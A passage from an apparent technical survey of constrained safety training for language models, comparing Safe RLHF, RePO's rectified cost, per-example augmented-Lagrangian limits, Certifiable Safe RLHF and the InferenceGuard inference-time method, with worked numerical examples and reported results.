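No published study has established why the one-shot models in 2025 fell 2.1 to 2.7 points short of requests of 3, 4 and 5. Zhang and colleagues report that one-shot training tends to fall short of small requests and exceed large ones, but they do not test why. Using too few responses per prompt should make models exceed positive requests, and the shortfalls are too large to be explained by noise in the evaluation. Other possible causes include incomplete training, the limits of the network and an unreported difference in how the researchers set λ.

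The helpfulness scores are some evidence of a training problem. For ideal policies, a λ that is too small lowers safety but raises the reward minus KL penalty. At a request of 3, however, the one-shot model was 1.9 points less helpful than the multi-shot model. With β = 0.1, its KL divergence would have to be about 19 lower to make up for this. Zhang and colleagues do not report the divergences, so it may have been. If the gap was smaller, the one-shot model was further from the best available policy. A small loss would be enough to explain the miss, since with L at 7.4, losing half a point of the Lagrangian permits a miss of 2.7 points.

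This does not explain why similar training came so close to the request in 2024. Huang and colleagues updated the model after every 16 pairs in 2024, while the one-shot baseline of Zhang and colleagues used batches of 32 in 2025. The 2024 runs therefore had about 5,100 updates, compared with 3,400 in 2025, despite making one fewer pass through the data. Too few updates would have left the 2025 models below the request, so they do not readily explain why those models overshot at 8 and 9.

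The relationship between λ and safety also seems to differ between the studies. Huang and colleagues needed a λ of 2.0 for a predicted improvement of 5.39. In the 2025 plot that varies the number of prompts, the λ axis stops near 1.2, although the requests go up to 10. The one-shot model for a request of 9 improved by 9.57 points. Both studies used the same reference model, score models and β, so the values of λ should have been similar. The data or the procedure probably changed, but neither paper gives enough detail to identify how. Repeated runs that report λ, the predicted improvement and the KL divergence for each request would help to distinguish between these explanations.

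### Is the model as safe as its score?

So far, a "miss" has meant a difference between the request and the learned safety score. Feedback during training cannot correct errors in that score, because the feedback relies on it.

Huang and colleagues' limit on the shortfall in true safety has an exact form. Let g be the true safety score and ĝ the learned one. For two random responses from the reference model to the same prompt, ε_g is the root-mean-square error in the learned gap between their scores. If the exact tilted policy π̂ meets the request b on the learned score, then

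$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] \;\ge\; b-\frac{\varepsilon_g}{\sqrt2}\Big(1+\sqrt{1+\chi^2}\Big), \qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\hat\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^2\right]-1$$

This uses the standard χ² divergence, which is twice the quantity in the paper's formula. The divergence is zero when the two policies match and grows quickly when the new policy gives more probability to responses that were rare under the reference model. If the reference model gives a response once in 1,000 times and the new policy always gives it, 1 + χ² is 1,000 and the allowance for error grows to 23 times ε_g.

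*Beyond exponential tilting* gives a general inequality, 1 + χ² ≥ exp(KL divergence), that shows how fast the allowance can grow. The allowance is 1.4 times ε_g when the policies agree, at least 5.9 times at a KL divergence of 4, and at least 106 times at 10. With a typical error of one point, the formula no longer guarantees any improvement for a request of 5 once the divergence reaches 4.

This is a worst case, but there is reason to expect true safety to fall below the learned score, because the tilted policy gives more weight to responses with high scores, including those scored high by mistake. With λ = 1 and β = 0.1, overrating a response's safety by half a point multiplies its odds by about 150.

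More preference data reduces ε_g, but slowly. Huang and colleagues cite a result in which the upper limit on the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, so halving ε_g takes four times as many. The result assumes that human choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Nobody can measure ε_g directly, because the true score is unknown.

Researchers can still check whether the scores predict human choices. Huang and colleagues did this with reliability diagrams, which group test pairs by the predicted probability of a preference and compare that probability with the share of raters' choices that agree. They describe even the Beaver models as miscalibrated, but give no single figure for the error. Because the pairs come from the existing dataset, the diagrams cannot show how accurate the scores are on new responses from an aligned model.

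GPT-4-turbo's comparisons do cover those new responses. A larger λ tended to raise the safety win rate and lower the helpfulness win rate, the same trade-off as in the Beaver scores.

But the judge measured helpfulness as well as safety. The instructions for the safety comparison began with a request to evaluate "helpfulness and quality", then listed 14 kinds of harm to consider. They also included a request for more helpful information once a response was safe. Zhang and colleagues corrected the opening for their comparisons with GPT-4o-mini but kept the request for helpful information. A response could therefore win on safety because it was more helpful than another safe response.

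One published answer shows how hard it can be to judge whether a response is safe. Huang and colleagues asked the MoCAN model with λ = 2, the largest weight they tested, how to write a phishing email. The answer begins by calling this illegal, then describes how such emails copy a company's style, link to fake websites and use urgent language. It ends by advising readers to be suspicious of emails that ask for personal information. One rater might call this a safe warning and another an outline of the method, but a learned score gives the answer only one number.

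## What can a satisfied average hide?

Suppose a model's responses score +10 for safety on 90% of prompts and −40 on the other 10%. The mean is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, which meets a threshold of zero even though one prompt in ten gets a severely unsafe response. If the safe responses scored +20 instead, the mean would rise to 14, but the unsafe responses would be just as harmful.

In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove a general version of this for a measure of harm that is never negative. If the limit on its mean is μ, a share α of examples can still exceed a level τ whenever ατ < μ. With a limit of 1, for example, almost 10% of examples can exceed 10. A learned cost can be negative, which allows even more unsafe responses. If safe responses have a cost of −15 and unsafe ones a cost of +5, the mean meets a limit of zero even when three-quarters of the responses are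 unsafe.

Lowering a cost that is already well below zero also adds little actual safety. In the cost model of Dai and colleagues, raters label a response with cost C unsafe with probability σ(C). Lowering a cost from +5 to −5 cuts this probability from 99.3% to 0.7%, while lowering another from −5 to −15 cuts it from 0.7% to almost zero. Both changes lower the mean cost equally, but only the first turns a probably unsafe response into a probably safe one.

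### One weight for every prompt

Constrained methods use the same λ for all prompts, but safety doesn't improve equally on all of them. The variance formula for the predicted improvement also holds for each prompt. As λ rises, the tilted policy's mean safety score on a prompt rises at a rate equal to the variance of its safety scores on that prompt, divided by β. If the responses to a prompt all have similar safety scores, raising λ barely changes their mean.

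Suppose a model receives an easy prompt and a hard prompt equally often. The reference model's response scores either +10 or −10 on the easy prompt, and either −4 or −6 on the hard one. The two possible responses to each prompt are equally likely and equally helpful. The scores have a variance of 100 on the easy prompt and 1 on the hard one.

The reference model's overall mean is −2.5. If the developer asks for a mean of zero, the ideal policy has λ/β of about 0.054. The mean rises from 0 to 4.95 on the easy prompt, but only from −5 to −4.95 on the hard prompt. The model meets the request exactly, but about 63% of its responses are unsafe, including every response to the hard prompt.

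This result is uneven because a single λ sets the same rate of trade-off on every prompt between safety and the combination of reward and KL penalty. The policy therefore makes most of its safety improvement on prompts where it loses little reward and adds little KL penalty, since this raises the average with the smallest total sacrifice.

A prompt with little variance initially can still improve if the reference model occasionally gives a safe response to it. As λ rises, that response becomes more likely and the variance grows. But if the response appears once in 1,000 samples, a developer who draws 128 will miss it 88% of the time. DPO has a similar problem when both responses in a training pair are unsafe, because the pair only shows which one is less harmful.

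The formula may exaggerate unevenness in real models because it treats each prompt separately. A network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so learning to refuse one dangerous request can make it refuse others. Zhang and colleagues report means and score distributions over all responses, which do not show how the improvement varied between prompts.

### Safety compensation

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this offsetting "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They argue that once the average meets its limit, training may mainly improve helpfulness and leave the remaining unsafe responses unchanged.

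*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) similarly objects that adjusting a Lagrange multiplier satisfies the constraint only on average. This matters especially for jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, because an attacker can choose the prompts where the model is weakest.

Peng and colleagues tested the problem on three sets of training prompts. The mean cost of Alpaca-7b-reproduced's responses was above zero on one set, close to zero on another and below zero on the third. Even on the set with a mean below zero, nearly half of the responses were unsafe. They trained the model on these sets with Safe RLHF, which limits the average cost, and with their own method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), using five random seeds.

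In the last steps of training, about a third of the responses in each batch of 128 were still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under RePO. When the mean cost started below the limit, Safe RLHF did not improve safety further.

### The rectified cost

RePO replaces the cost with the rectified cost, which is zero for every safe response:

$$C^+(x,y) = \max\{C(x,y),\,0\}$$

Safe responses can no longer offset unsafe ones. In the opening example, 10% of responses are unsafe and each has a cost of 40, so the mean rectified cost is 4 no matter how safe the other responses are.

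The rectified cost is never negative, so its mean can be zero only if it is zero for every response the language model can give. Requiring a mean of zero therefore constrains every response, and a language model that meets the requirement gives none that the cost model judges unsafe. Peng and colleagues often describe this as a constraint on every prompt, but it is stricter because it applies to every response.

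They then rewrite the problem with a penalty λ:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\Big\{J(\pi) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C^+]\Big\}$$

Here J is the mean reward minus the KL penalty, as before. Raising λ lowers the expression without limit for any policy that gives unsafe responses, so such a policy can't be the best. When a policy gives none, the λ term is zero and only J remains. Once the KL penalty is counted, the best policy is therefore the most helpful one that never gives an unsafe response.

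Peng and colleagues treat λ as a penalty that never decreases, rather than as a Lagrange multiplier that settles at a finite value. They do so because strong duality normally requires some policy to satisfy the constraint with room to spare, and no policy can have a mean rectified cost below zero. At any finite λ, the ideal policy still gives some probability to every unsafe response that the reference model can produce, so training can only approach the goal.

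### How RePO trains a model

RePO uses PPO, like Safe RLHF, but treats safe and unsafe responses differently. Each step has four parts:

1. The model responds to a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the responses.
2. For safe responses, training increases only the reward. For unsafe ones, it increases (reward − λ × cost)/(1 + λ).
3. PPO updates the model using both groups.
4. λ rises by a step size times the batch's mean rectified cost, up to a fixed maximum.

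For Alpaca, λ could range from 1 to 15, with a step size of 0.1. If the mean rectified cost stayed at 2, λ would rise by 0.2 per step and cover the whole range in 70 steps.

The split is necessary because PPO learns from advantages, which compare each response with what the model was expected to do. A response can be safer than expected and still be unsafe, so rectifying the advantage itself would not separate safe from unsafe responses.

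However, the split does not reproduce the rectified objective exactly. Let V(x) be the expected cost on prompt x. If we treat each response as a single step and ignore PPO's limits on the size of an update, the cost part of the update lowers

$$\mathbb{E}[C^+] - V(x)\,P(C>0)$$

with V(x) held fixed. When the expected cost is negative, this reduces both the rectified cost and the share of unsafe responses. When it is positive, the update can make some unsafe responses more likely. For example, if the expected cost is 10, a response with a cost of 2 is better than expected, so the cost term raises its probability. On the hardest prompts, RePO may therefore first make responses less harmful before it makes them safe.

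### RePO's results for safety and helpfulness

Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7b-reproduced and Llama-3.2-3B, using the Beaver models both for training and for scoring responses to the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts. They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and safety in succession. They used the published Safe RLHF and SACPO models for Alpaca and trained the baselines themselves for Llama.

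They also asked GPT-4o to rate the safety of responses to 518 prompts, 100 from PKU-SafeRLHF and 418 from four sets of harmful or controversial requests. They counted a response as safe if GPT-4o rated it above 5 out of 10.

| Starting model | Method | Change in mean reward | Mean cost | Unsafe by cost model | Not safe by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 7B | none | – | 6.24 | 56.0% | 76.3% |
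| Alpaca, 7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 9.4% | 48.8% |
| Alpaca, 7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 19.3% | 40.5% |
| Alpaca, 7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 3.9% | 28.0% |
| Llama, 3B | none | – | 7.51 | 58.4% | 78.0% |
| Llama, 3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 23.3% | 54.1% |
| Llama, 3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 46.3% | 75.1% |
| Llama, 3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 8.5% | 31.4% |

RePO produced the fewest unsafe responses for both starting models, and it was the only method that did not lower Alpaca's mean reward. SACPO increased Llama's reward much more than RePO did, but left Llama's mean cost above zero.

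GPT-4o's ratings support the gain in safety. On the 100 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, the share of responses it did not rate as safe was 6% for the RePO-trained Alpaca and 19% for the Safe RLHF model. Both models did much worse on a set of instructions that could lead to physical injury, with shares of 51% and 78%. A model can therefore give few unsafe responses to prompts like those in training but many to other kinds.

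In direct comparisons, GPT-4o was asked to prioritize harmlessness but also consider helpfulness and detail. On the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, it preferred the RePO-trained Alpaca 63% of the time and the Safe RLHF model 18% of the time. For the Llama models, each method won 42% of the comparisons.

### Was Safe RLHF within its limit?

The finding that a third of each batch was unsafe shows safety compensation only if the mean cost was within its limit at the same time. Peng and colleagues plot the mean cost during training but do not state its value alongside the one-third figure.

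In tests, the Llama model trained with Safe RLHF had a mean cost of −6.92, well below its limit of zero, yet 23.3% of its responses were unsafe. For the overall mean to be that low, its safe responses must have averaged −9.0 or less.

The same results suggest that it is normal for a third of responses to be unsafe when the mean cost is close to the limit. Interpolating between the Llama models trained with SACPO and Safe RLHF gives an unsafe share of about 38% at a mean cost of zero. This is only a rough guide to the earlier experiment, which used Alpaca and selected training prompts.

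### Would a stricter average do as well?

A developer can set a limit below zero, as Dai and colleagues did when they lowered theirs to −3 in the later rounds of Safe RLHF. Peng and colleagues did not test whether a stricter limit on the average would match RePO.

Their table suggests that it might reduce unsafe responses by nearly as much. Across the eight models, a lower mean cost almost always goes with a smaller unsafe share, whichever method produced it. Safe RLHF on Alpaca and RePO on Llama reached nearly the same mean cost (−12.50 and −12.43) and similar unsafe shares (9.4% and 8.5%).

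For Alpaca, a straight line through the SACPO and Safe RLHF results predicts an unsafe share of 6.2% at RePO's mean cost. RePO's actual share was 3.9%. By this estimate, more than half of RePO's advantage over Safe RLHF comes from its lower mean cost, and the rest may come from rectification or other differences in training.

The RePO and Safe RLHF models differed in several ways besides rectification, although Peng and colleagues say that comparing them isolates its effect. For Llama, the language model's learning rate was 2.5 times as high with RePO, and RePO also multiplied the reward term by 0.05, a setting they do not list for Safe RLHF. For Alpaca, the Safe RLHF model came from another team's training run.

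The theoretical case for rectification is stronger on helpfulness. Any policy trained with a limit on the average has some mean rectified cost. If that value is set as the limit on rectified cost, the policy satisfies it, so the ideal policy under that limit has at least as high a J. A stricter limit on the average can achieve the same rectified cost, but it may sacrifice helpfulness by making already safe responses safer.

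For example, suppose the reference model gives three responses to a prompt with equal probability:

- a harmful answer with reward 3 and cost +5;
- a careful answer with reward 2 and cost −1;
- a refusal with reward 0 and cost −10.

The table compares the ideal policies when β is 0.1 and λ is just large enough to reduce the harmful answer to one response in 1,000.

| Penalty on | λ | Careful answer | Refusal | Mean reward | Mean cost |
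|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cost | 0.245 | 11% | 89% | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| rectified cost | 0.338 | 99.9% | almost never | 2.0 | −1.0 |

Both policies are equally likely to give the harmful answer. Penalising the ordinary cost also favours the refusal over the careful answer, because the refusal's cost is nine points lower. The rectified cost treats both answers as equally safe, so the more helpful one is preferred. In practice, the difference between the two penalties depends on how much lower the cost model scores refusals than careful answers.

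### Did the models refuse less often?

Peng and colleagues argue that a limit on the average can leave some responses "overly restrictive while others remain unsafe". Their experiments address the unsafe responses but do not measure how often models refuse harmless requests. The four additional prompt sets contain harmful or controversial requests, so a model that refused too much could still do well on them.

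RePO's mean reward was 1.72 points higher than Safe RLHF's for Alpaca and 1.36 points higher for Llama, which is indirect evidence that RePO avoids unnecessary refusals. But the reward model may score longer refusals higher than shorter ones. When asked for a baseball player's home address, the Alpaca model trained with Safe RLHF declined in one sentence. The RePO-trained model also declined, but added advice about social media and privacy, thanked the user and ended with a disclaimer. A direct test would count refusals on harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

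### When the average and the worst responses improve together

The worst responses can still improve under a limit on the average. Zhang and colleagues compared the safety scores of a one-shot model and a model trained with CAID, their multi-shot method, at a requested margin of 5. The CAID model had a higher mean score, partly because it gave fewer severely unsafe responses, those scoring below −20. It also gave more responses with scores near 20.

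The one-shot model fell well short of the requested margin, so this comparison does not show what happens when two models have the same average. Zhang and colleagues also do not report what share of responses scored below zero. That share was probably still large for the CAID model, because Peng and colleagues measured a mean cost of 6.24 for the same starting model, and CAID's improvement of 5.76 would leave the mean slightly on the unsafe side of zero.

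Fine-tuning on safe responses can make harmful responses less common without making the worst ones less harmful. Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned the language model Qwen-3.5-4B on 5,000 safe responses and used a classifier to estimate the probability that each response to 700 harmful prompts was harmful. The share of responses above the classifier's threshold fell from 43.0% to 35.0%, but the 90th percentile of the estimated probability rose from 0.707 to 0.738. The rise is small and comes from a single fine-tuned model.

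## Can every prompt or response be held to its own limit?

A developer can stop safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones by setting a separate limit for each prompt or each response. Every limit then needs its own multiplier. With a limit on the mean safety score of each prompt, the ideal solution is still a tilted policy, but its weight depends on the prompt:

$$\pi(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)+\lambda(x)\,g(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

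Prompts that already meet the limit have λ(x) = 0, and the others get as much weight as they need. In the last section's example, if the limit is zero on each prompt, the easy prompt gets no weight because its mean is already zero. The hard prompt can't meet the limit, since even its safest response scores −4.

### Multipliers that grow without bound

A search for the hard prompt's multiplier would raise it forever, and the same can happen even when some policy meets the limit. In the example with a helpful but unsafe response A and a safe but useless response B, a limit of zero on every response rules out A. When the multiplier is λ, the ideal policy gives B e^(2λ−2) times as often as A. Reducing A to one response in 1,000 takes a λ of 4.5, and reducing it to one in a million takes 7.9. Each further tenfold reduction adds 1.15, so no finite λ eliminates A.

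The policy that this search approaches is nevertheless well defined: it always gives B. In general, the best policy under a per-response limit is the ideal policy for reward alone, with the violating responses removed:

$$\pi(y|x) \;\propto\; \begin{cases}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta} & \text{if } g(x,y)\ge \bar b\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A policy that gives only acceptable responses exists whenever the reference model can give at least one acceptable response to each prompt. If the reward-only policy gives an acceptable response with probability p, removing the unacceptable responses lowers the reward minus KL penalty for that prompt by β log(1/p), which is finite. In the example, p is 0.12 and β is 1, so the loss is about 2.1. With β = 0.1, the loss is only 1.4 even if p is one in a million.

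A per-response limit therefore doesn't necessarily reduce an ideal policy's performance much. Training a network to meet the limit is harder because the output layer gives every token a positive probability, so training can make a violating response rare but can't exclude it.

Impossible limits also do more damage in a network than in the ideal solution, where each one affects only its own prompt. A network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an example whose multiplier keeps growing can come to dominate training. Mislabelled examples can have the same effect. If a harmless question is labelled "unsafe", the network is trained to refuse it but answer nearly identical questions normally, and the multipliers for both keep rising.

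### One multiplier per training example

In July 2026, Hounie and colleagues proposed a method that minimises an average loss while limiting each training example separately. Let ℓ_i be the loss on example i and v_i the amount by which the example violates its limit, which is negative if it meets the limit with room to spare. An ordinary Lagrangian would minimise the average of ℓ_i + λ_i v_i. Their method uses an augmented Lagrangian, which replaces the linear term with a partly quadratic one:

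$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ell_i+\alpha\,\max\left\{0,\;v_i+\frac{\lambda_i}{2\alpha}\right\}^2-\frac{\lambda_i^2}{4\alpha}\right]$$

Here α is a fixed positive number. When the term inside the maximum is positive, the loss on the example equals ℓ_i + λ_i v_i + αv_i², so large violations increase the loss disproportionately.

The quadratic term matters because the problem is not convex in a network's parameters. Suppose training can reach only three policies, and there is one example with one limit:

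| Policy | Loss | Violation | Ordinary Lagrangian, λ = 2.5 | Augmented Lagrangian, λ = 2.5, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | −2 | 5 | 8.4 |

Policy 2 has the lowest loss among the policies that meet the limit, but no value of λ makes it the minimum of the ordinary Lagrangian. Policy 1 has a lower value when λ is below 3, and policy 3 has a lower value when λ is above 2. The augmented Lagrangian selects policy 2.

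The algorithm repeats three steps on small batches:

1. Compute the loss and the violation of each example in the batch.
2. Raise λ_i by a step size times v_i if the example violates its limit, and lower it, but not below zero, if the example meets the limit with room to spare.
3. Update the network once, giving the constraint on example i a weight of max{0, λ_i + 2αv_i}.

Computing the loss also gives the violations, so limiting each example separately adds negligible work. In one experiment, a pass through the data took about 910 seconds with a limit on each example and 939 with a limit on the average.

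### Putting a price on relaxation

To keep impossible limits and outliers from taking over, Hounie and colleagues let training loosen each limit at a price. Example i must satisfy v_i ≤ u_i instead of v_i ≤ 0, and the relaxation u_i adds κu_i² to the loss. (They call the price β, which here denotes the KL penalty.) Relaxing a limit slightly further saves λ_i per unit and costs 2κu_i per unit, so the best relaxation is

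$$u_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{2\kappa}$$

The multiplier therefore stops growing when it reaches 2κ times the remaining violation. The hard prompt above always misses its limit by at least 4 points, so with κ = 0.1 its multiplier stops at about 0.8.

The penalty is quadratic, so one violation of 3 points adds as much to it as nine violations of 1 point. A rule that exempted 5% of examples would ignore how badly those examples failed. But the quadratic penalty treats a mislabelled example the same as a dangerous prompt that is hard to make safe, and it relaxes the limit on both.

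### Three tasks

Hounie and colleagues tested the method on three tasks:

- **Safe instruction following.** A Llama model with 7 billion parameters had to stay close to a helpful but unsafe version of itself on ordinary prompts. The limits set a minimum likelihood of a standard refusal for each unsafe prompt and a maximum for each safe one.
- **Function calling.** Models with about 1 billion parameters had to choose between calling a software tool, asking a follow-up question, reporting that no suitable tool exists and answering directly. The limits required a high likelihood for the correct choice and a low one for each wrong choice.
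- **Re-ranking.** A small model had to order ten passages by relevance to a query while favouring short ones. The limits required the correct passage to outscore each of the other nine by a set margin.

The table compares limits on each example with a limit on the average and a fixed penalty. "Worst 5%" is the mean violation among the 5% of test examples with the largest violations. "Loss" is the average quantity that training minimises, measured here on test examples. Each task has its own units.

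| Method | Safety: worst 5% | Safety: loss | Function calling: worst 5% | Function calling: loss | Re-ranking: worst 5% | Re-ranking: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 0.32 | 1.9 | 16 | 8.2 | 105 | 33 |
| Limit on the average | 0.31 | 0.38 | 18 | 7 | 120 | 42 |
| Limit per example | 0.09 | 0.19 | 9.4 | 7.5 | 2.4 | 8.2 |

Limits on each example reduced the worst violations in all three tasks and gave the lowest loss in two of them. In the third, function calling, the loss was slightly higher than with a limit on the average, but the difference is within the reported spread.

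The re-ranking results show why a stricter average limit may not help the worst cases. As the developers tightened the limit, the average margin of compliance rose from 59 to 155 points, but the worst 5% still missed by 112 to 145 points. Raising a fixed penalty from 0.1 to 10 did cut the worst violations, from 224 to 21, although Hounie and colleagues state that a heavier penalty leaves large violations mostly unchanged. It also increased the loss from 2.4 to 81.

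Part of the fifty-fold gap in the table comes from the scale of the scores, because a re-ranker can enlarge its margins on easy queries by inflating them all. Mean reciprocal rank avoids this because it depends only on the order of the passages. It is 1 when the correct passage always comes first and 0.5 when it always comes second. With limits on each example, it was 0.74, the same as for a model trained on relevance alone, and the top three passages were 9% shorter than that model's. With a limit on the average, mean reciprocal rank was at most 0.64. Without the quadratic term, the best value was 0.71.

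In function calling, the main gain was more even performance. For the Llama model, the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) on follow-up questions rose from 60 with the average limit to 77, while the score on requests that no tool could handle fell from 87 to 79.

### What the safety limits cost

For the safety task, Hounie and colleagues counted refusals of held-out unsafe prompts from BeaverTails and used a Beaver cost model to judge responses to PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. GPT-5.1 compared answers to ordinary instructions with the starting model's answers, and a score of 50% means equal quality.

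| Training | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless by cost model | Win rate on ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 29.9% | 50.0% |
| Average limit, loose | 39.7% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| Average limit, medium | 70.0% | 88.0% | 44.2% |
| Average limit, strict | 100.0% | 96.4% | 41.2% |
| Limit per example | 99.8% | 96.6% | 45.0% |
| Relaxed, price 20 | 73.0% | 76.6% | 46.8% |
| Relaxed, price 5 | 21.0% | 45.8% | 49.9% |

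At nearly the same level of safety, limits on each example reduced the win rate by 5 points, compared with 8.8 points for the strict average limit. Relaxing the limits on each example recovered most of the lost helpfulness but made the model much less safe. The relaxed model with a penalty of 20 had a higher win rate than the model with the medium average limit but gave fewer harmless responses, so relaxation was not clearly better.

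The size of the advantage is uncertain. In a second summary, which gives spreads, the strict average limit yields 78% ± 30 harmless responses instead of 96.4%, while limits on each example yield a stable 96% ± 2.

These limits apply to training prompts and constrain the likelihood of one fixed refusal, not the safety of every response. Each limit is on the average log-likelihood per token, so a limit of −0.08 allows a ten-token refusal to have a probability as low as 45%. The limits do not restrict what the model says when it doesn't give that refusal.

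There is also no guarantee for new prompts. The improvements carried over to test data in the three tasks above, but not when Hounie and colleagues trained on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, the dataset behind most of the results in earlier sections. On that dataset, the limits changed the likelihoods on training examples but barely changed those on test examples. They then switched to BeaverTails and kept only examples on which all the annotators agreed. When labels are noisier, a separate multiplier for each example may mostly help a network memorise those labels.

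### Does the older cost model react to keywords?

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* changes both the cost model and the way training enforces the limit. It argues that the cost model of Dai and colleagues responds to alarming words instead of meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response says that this is impossible without tools and suggests a locksmith. The older model gave this harmless answer a score of 0.80, which is on the unsafe side.

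The replacement learns from safe and unsafe labels, without rankings. The researchers fine-tuned the last six layers of a Llama-2-7B chat model on 2,500 labelled responses so that it outputs a probability of harm. They also trained a version on the Safe RLHF data and compared it with the older model on 1,000 test responses. The older model flagged 422 of the 466 safe responses as unsafe, while the new version flagged 22. The older model caught all 534 unsafe responses, and the new version missed 8.

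These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Dai and colleagues, whose cost model put 85.83% to 95.62% of responses on the correct side of zero, compared with 57.8% here. The older model's scores in the published examples lie between 0.68 and 0.84, although Beaver costs normally spread over tens of points, so the scores may have been rescaled in a way that moved the boundary. The older model also classified only 14 responses to 200 harmful prompts as correct refusals, while human raters accepted 179. A misplaced boundary would explain this gap just as well as sensitivity to keywords would.

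*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also gives a theoretical reason for the errors. Five responses to a prompt yield ten comparisons but only five labels, so the rankings could outweigh the labels and push a safe response's cost above zero. However, the loss of Dai and colleagues includes the labels of both responses with every comparison. If raters always judge one safe response to be more harmful than another whose cost is −0.9, the ranking and label terms balance when the first response's cost is −0.45, which is still safe.

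### A fixed penalty on the mean

During training, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the mean cost exceeds its limit d:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\lambda\,\max\big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C]-d,\;0\big\}$$

The training also includes the usual KL penalty. Unlike RePO, the method averages the costs before rectifying them, so safe responses can offset unsafe ones. The paper states that the objective enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)".

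The method gives a simpler way to hit the average limit exactly. The penalty has a kink at the limit, so λ only needs to be large enough. In the two-response example, a request of 0.5 needs a λ of exactly 1.55 in the ordinary Lagrangian, and a λ of 2 overshoots to 0.76. With the rectified penalty, the ideal policy lands exactly on 0.5 for every λ above 1.55. Optimisation theorists call this an exact penalty.

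The paper's guarantee uses a cruder condition that does not require knowing the right multiplier. If rewards are at most R_max and λ ≥ R_max/ε, the best policy for this objective has a mean cost of at most d + ε. If its mean cost were higher, its objective would be below R_max − λε, which is at most zero, while a policy that meets the limit scores at least zero. The last step assumes that rewards are never negative. If they range from −R_max to R_max, λ must be twice as large. The proof also omits the KL penalty and assumes that at least one policy meets the limit.

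"Certifiable" therefore describes the average learned cost of an exactly optimal policy over the training distribution of prompts. It doesn't cover individual responses, prompts chosen by an attacker, or the network that training produces. The researchers chose λ by experiment, without using R_max. They list a λ of 20 and limits of −0.4 and −0.5, even though the new costs lie between 0 and 1. If those limits are meant literally, no policy can meet them, so the penalty would never switch off and would act as an ordinary fixed weight.

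The experiments separate the effects of the two changes. Human evaluators judged responses to 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests in ten categories.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | adjustable multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | fixed rectified penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New | adjustable multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
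| New | fixed rectified penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% |

Each change helped, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. WildGuard, an external safety classifier, showed a similar pattern. The researchers modelled 200 of the prompts in their own dataset on the benchmark, so it is not entirely independent. Even so, 8.5% of the full method's responses were unsafe.

Human raters compared the model trained with this method to Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. They preferred it 54% of the time for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness, with ties counted as half. But a heavier penalty reduced helpfulness. With λ = 30, all the plotted responses were on the safe side, but many had low rewards.

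*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also limits each response with a selection rule, best-of-N sampling with r − λ max{C − d, 0} as the score. If at least one candidate is within the limit, the same condition on λ keeps the cost of the chosen response below d + ε, on new prompts as well as old ones. If a model answers a given prompt safely 10% of the time, a set of ten candidates will include a safe response 65% of the time. In a test with ten candidates for each of 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of the selected responses safe and 73 both safe and helpful. With the same rule applied to the Safe RLHF model, 49 were judged safe and 44 both safe and helpful.

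### A safety budget for each response

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, also leave the language model unchanged, but they enforce the limit while it is still writing. Each response starts with a safety budget. Every token can have a cost, which the system subtracts from what remains:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - c_t, \qquad z_0 = \text{the budget}$$

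(The full version also discounts later costs.) If the budget runs out, the response receives an infinite penalty. With a budget of 10, for example, passages with costs of 4, 3 and 2 leave 1, so another passage with a cost of 2 would break the limit. The proof assumes that costs are never negative, so adding harmless text can't restore the budget. Each response has its own budget, so low costs in one response can't offset high costs in another.

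The guarantee follows from the infinite penalty, because any policy with a positive probability of exceeding the budget has an infinite expected penalty. So if the best policy has a finite expected penalty, it stays within the budget with probability one, or "almost surely". In the two-response example, λ could only approach this limit. The finite-penalty condition fails when no response to a prompt fits the budget.

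Finding the best policy exactly would mean considering every possible continuation, so the practical system, InferenceGuard, generates several continuations a block of tokens at a time and keeps the most promising. A small network, the critic, reads the language model's internal state and predicts whether the finished response will stay within its budget and how helpful it will be. Ji and colleagues trained the critic on five responses to each training prompt. The system gives a large finite penalty to continuations predicted to exceed the budget. When none looks safe, it samples again and avoids the tokens it has just tried at the same positions.

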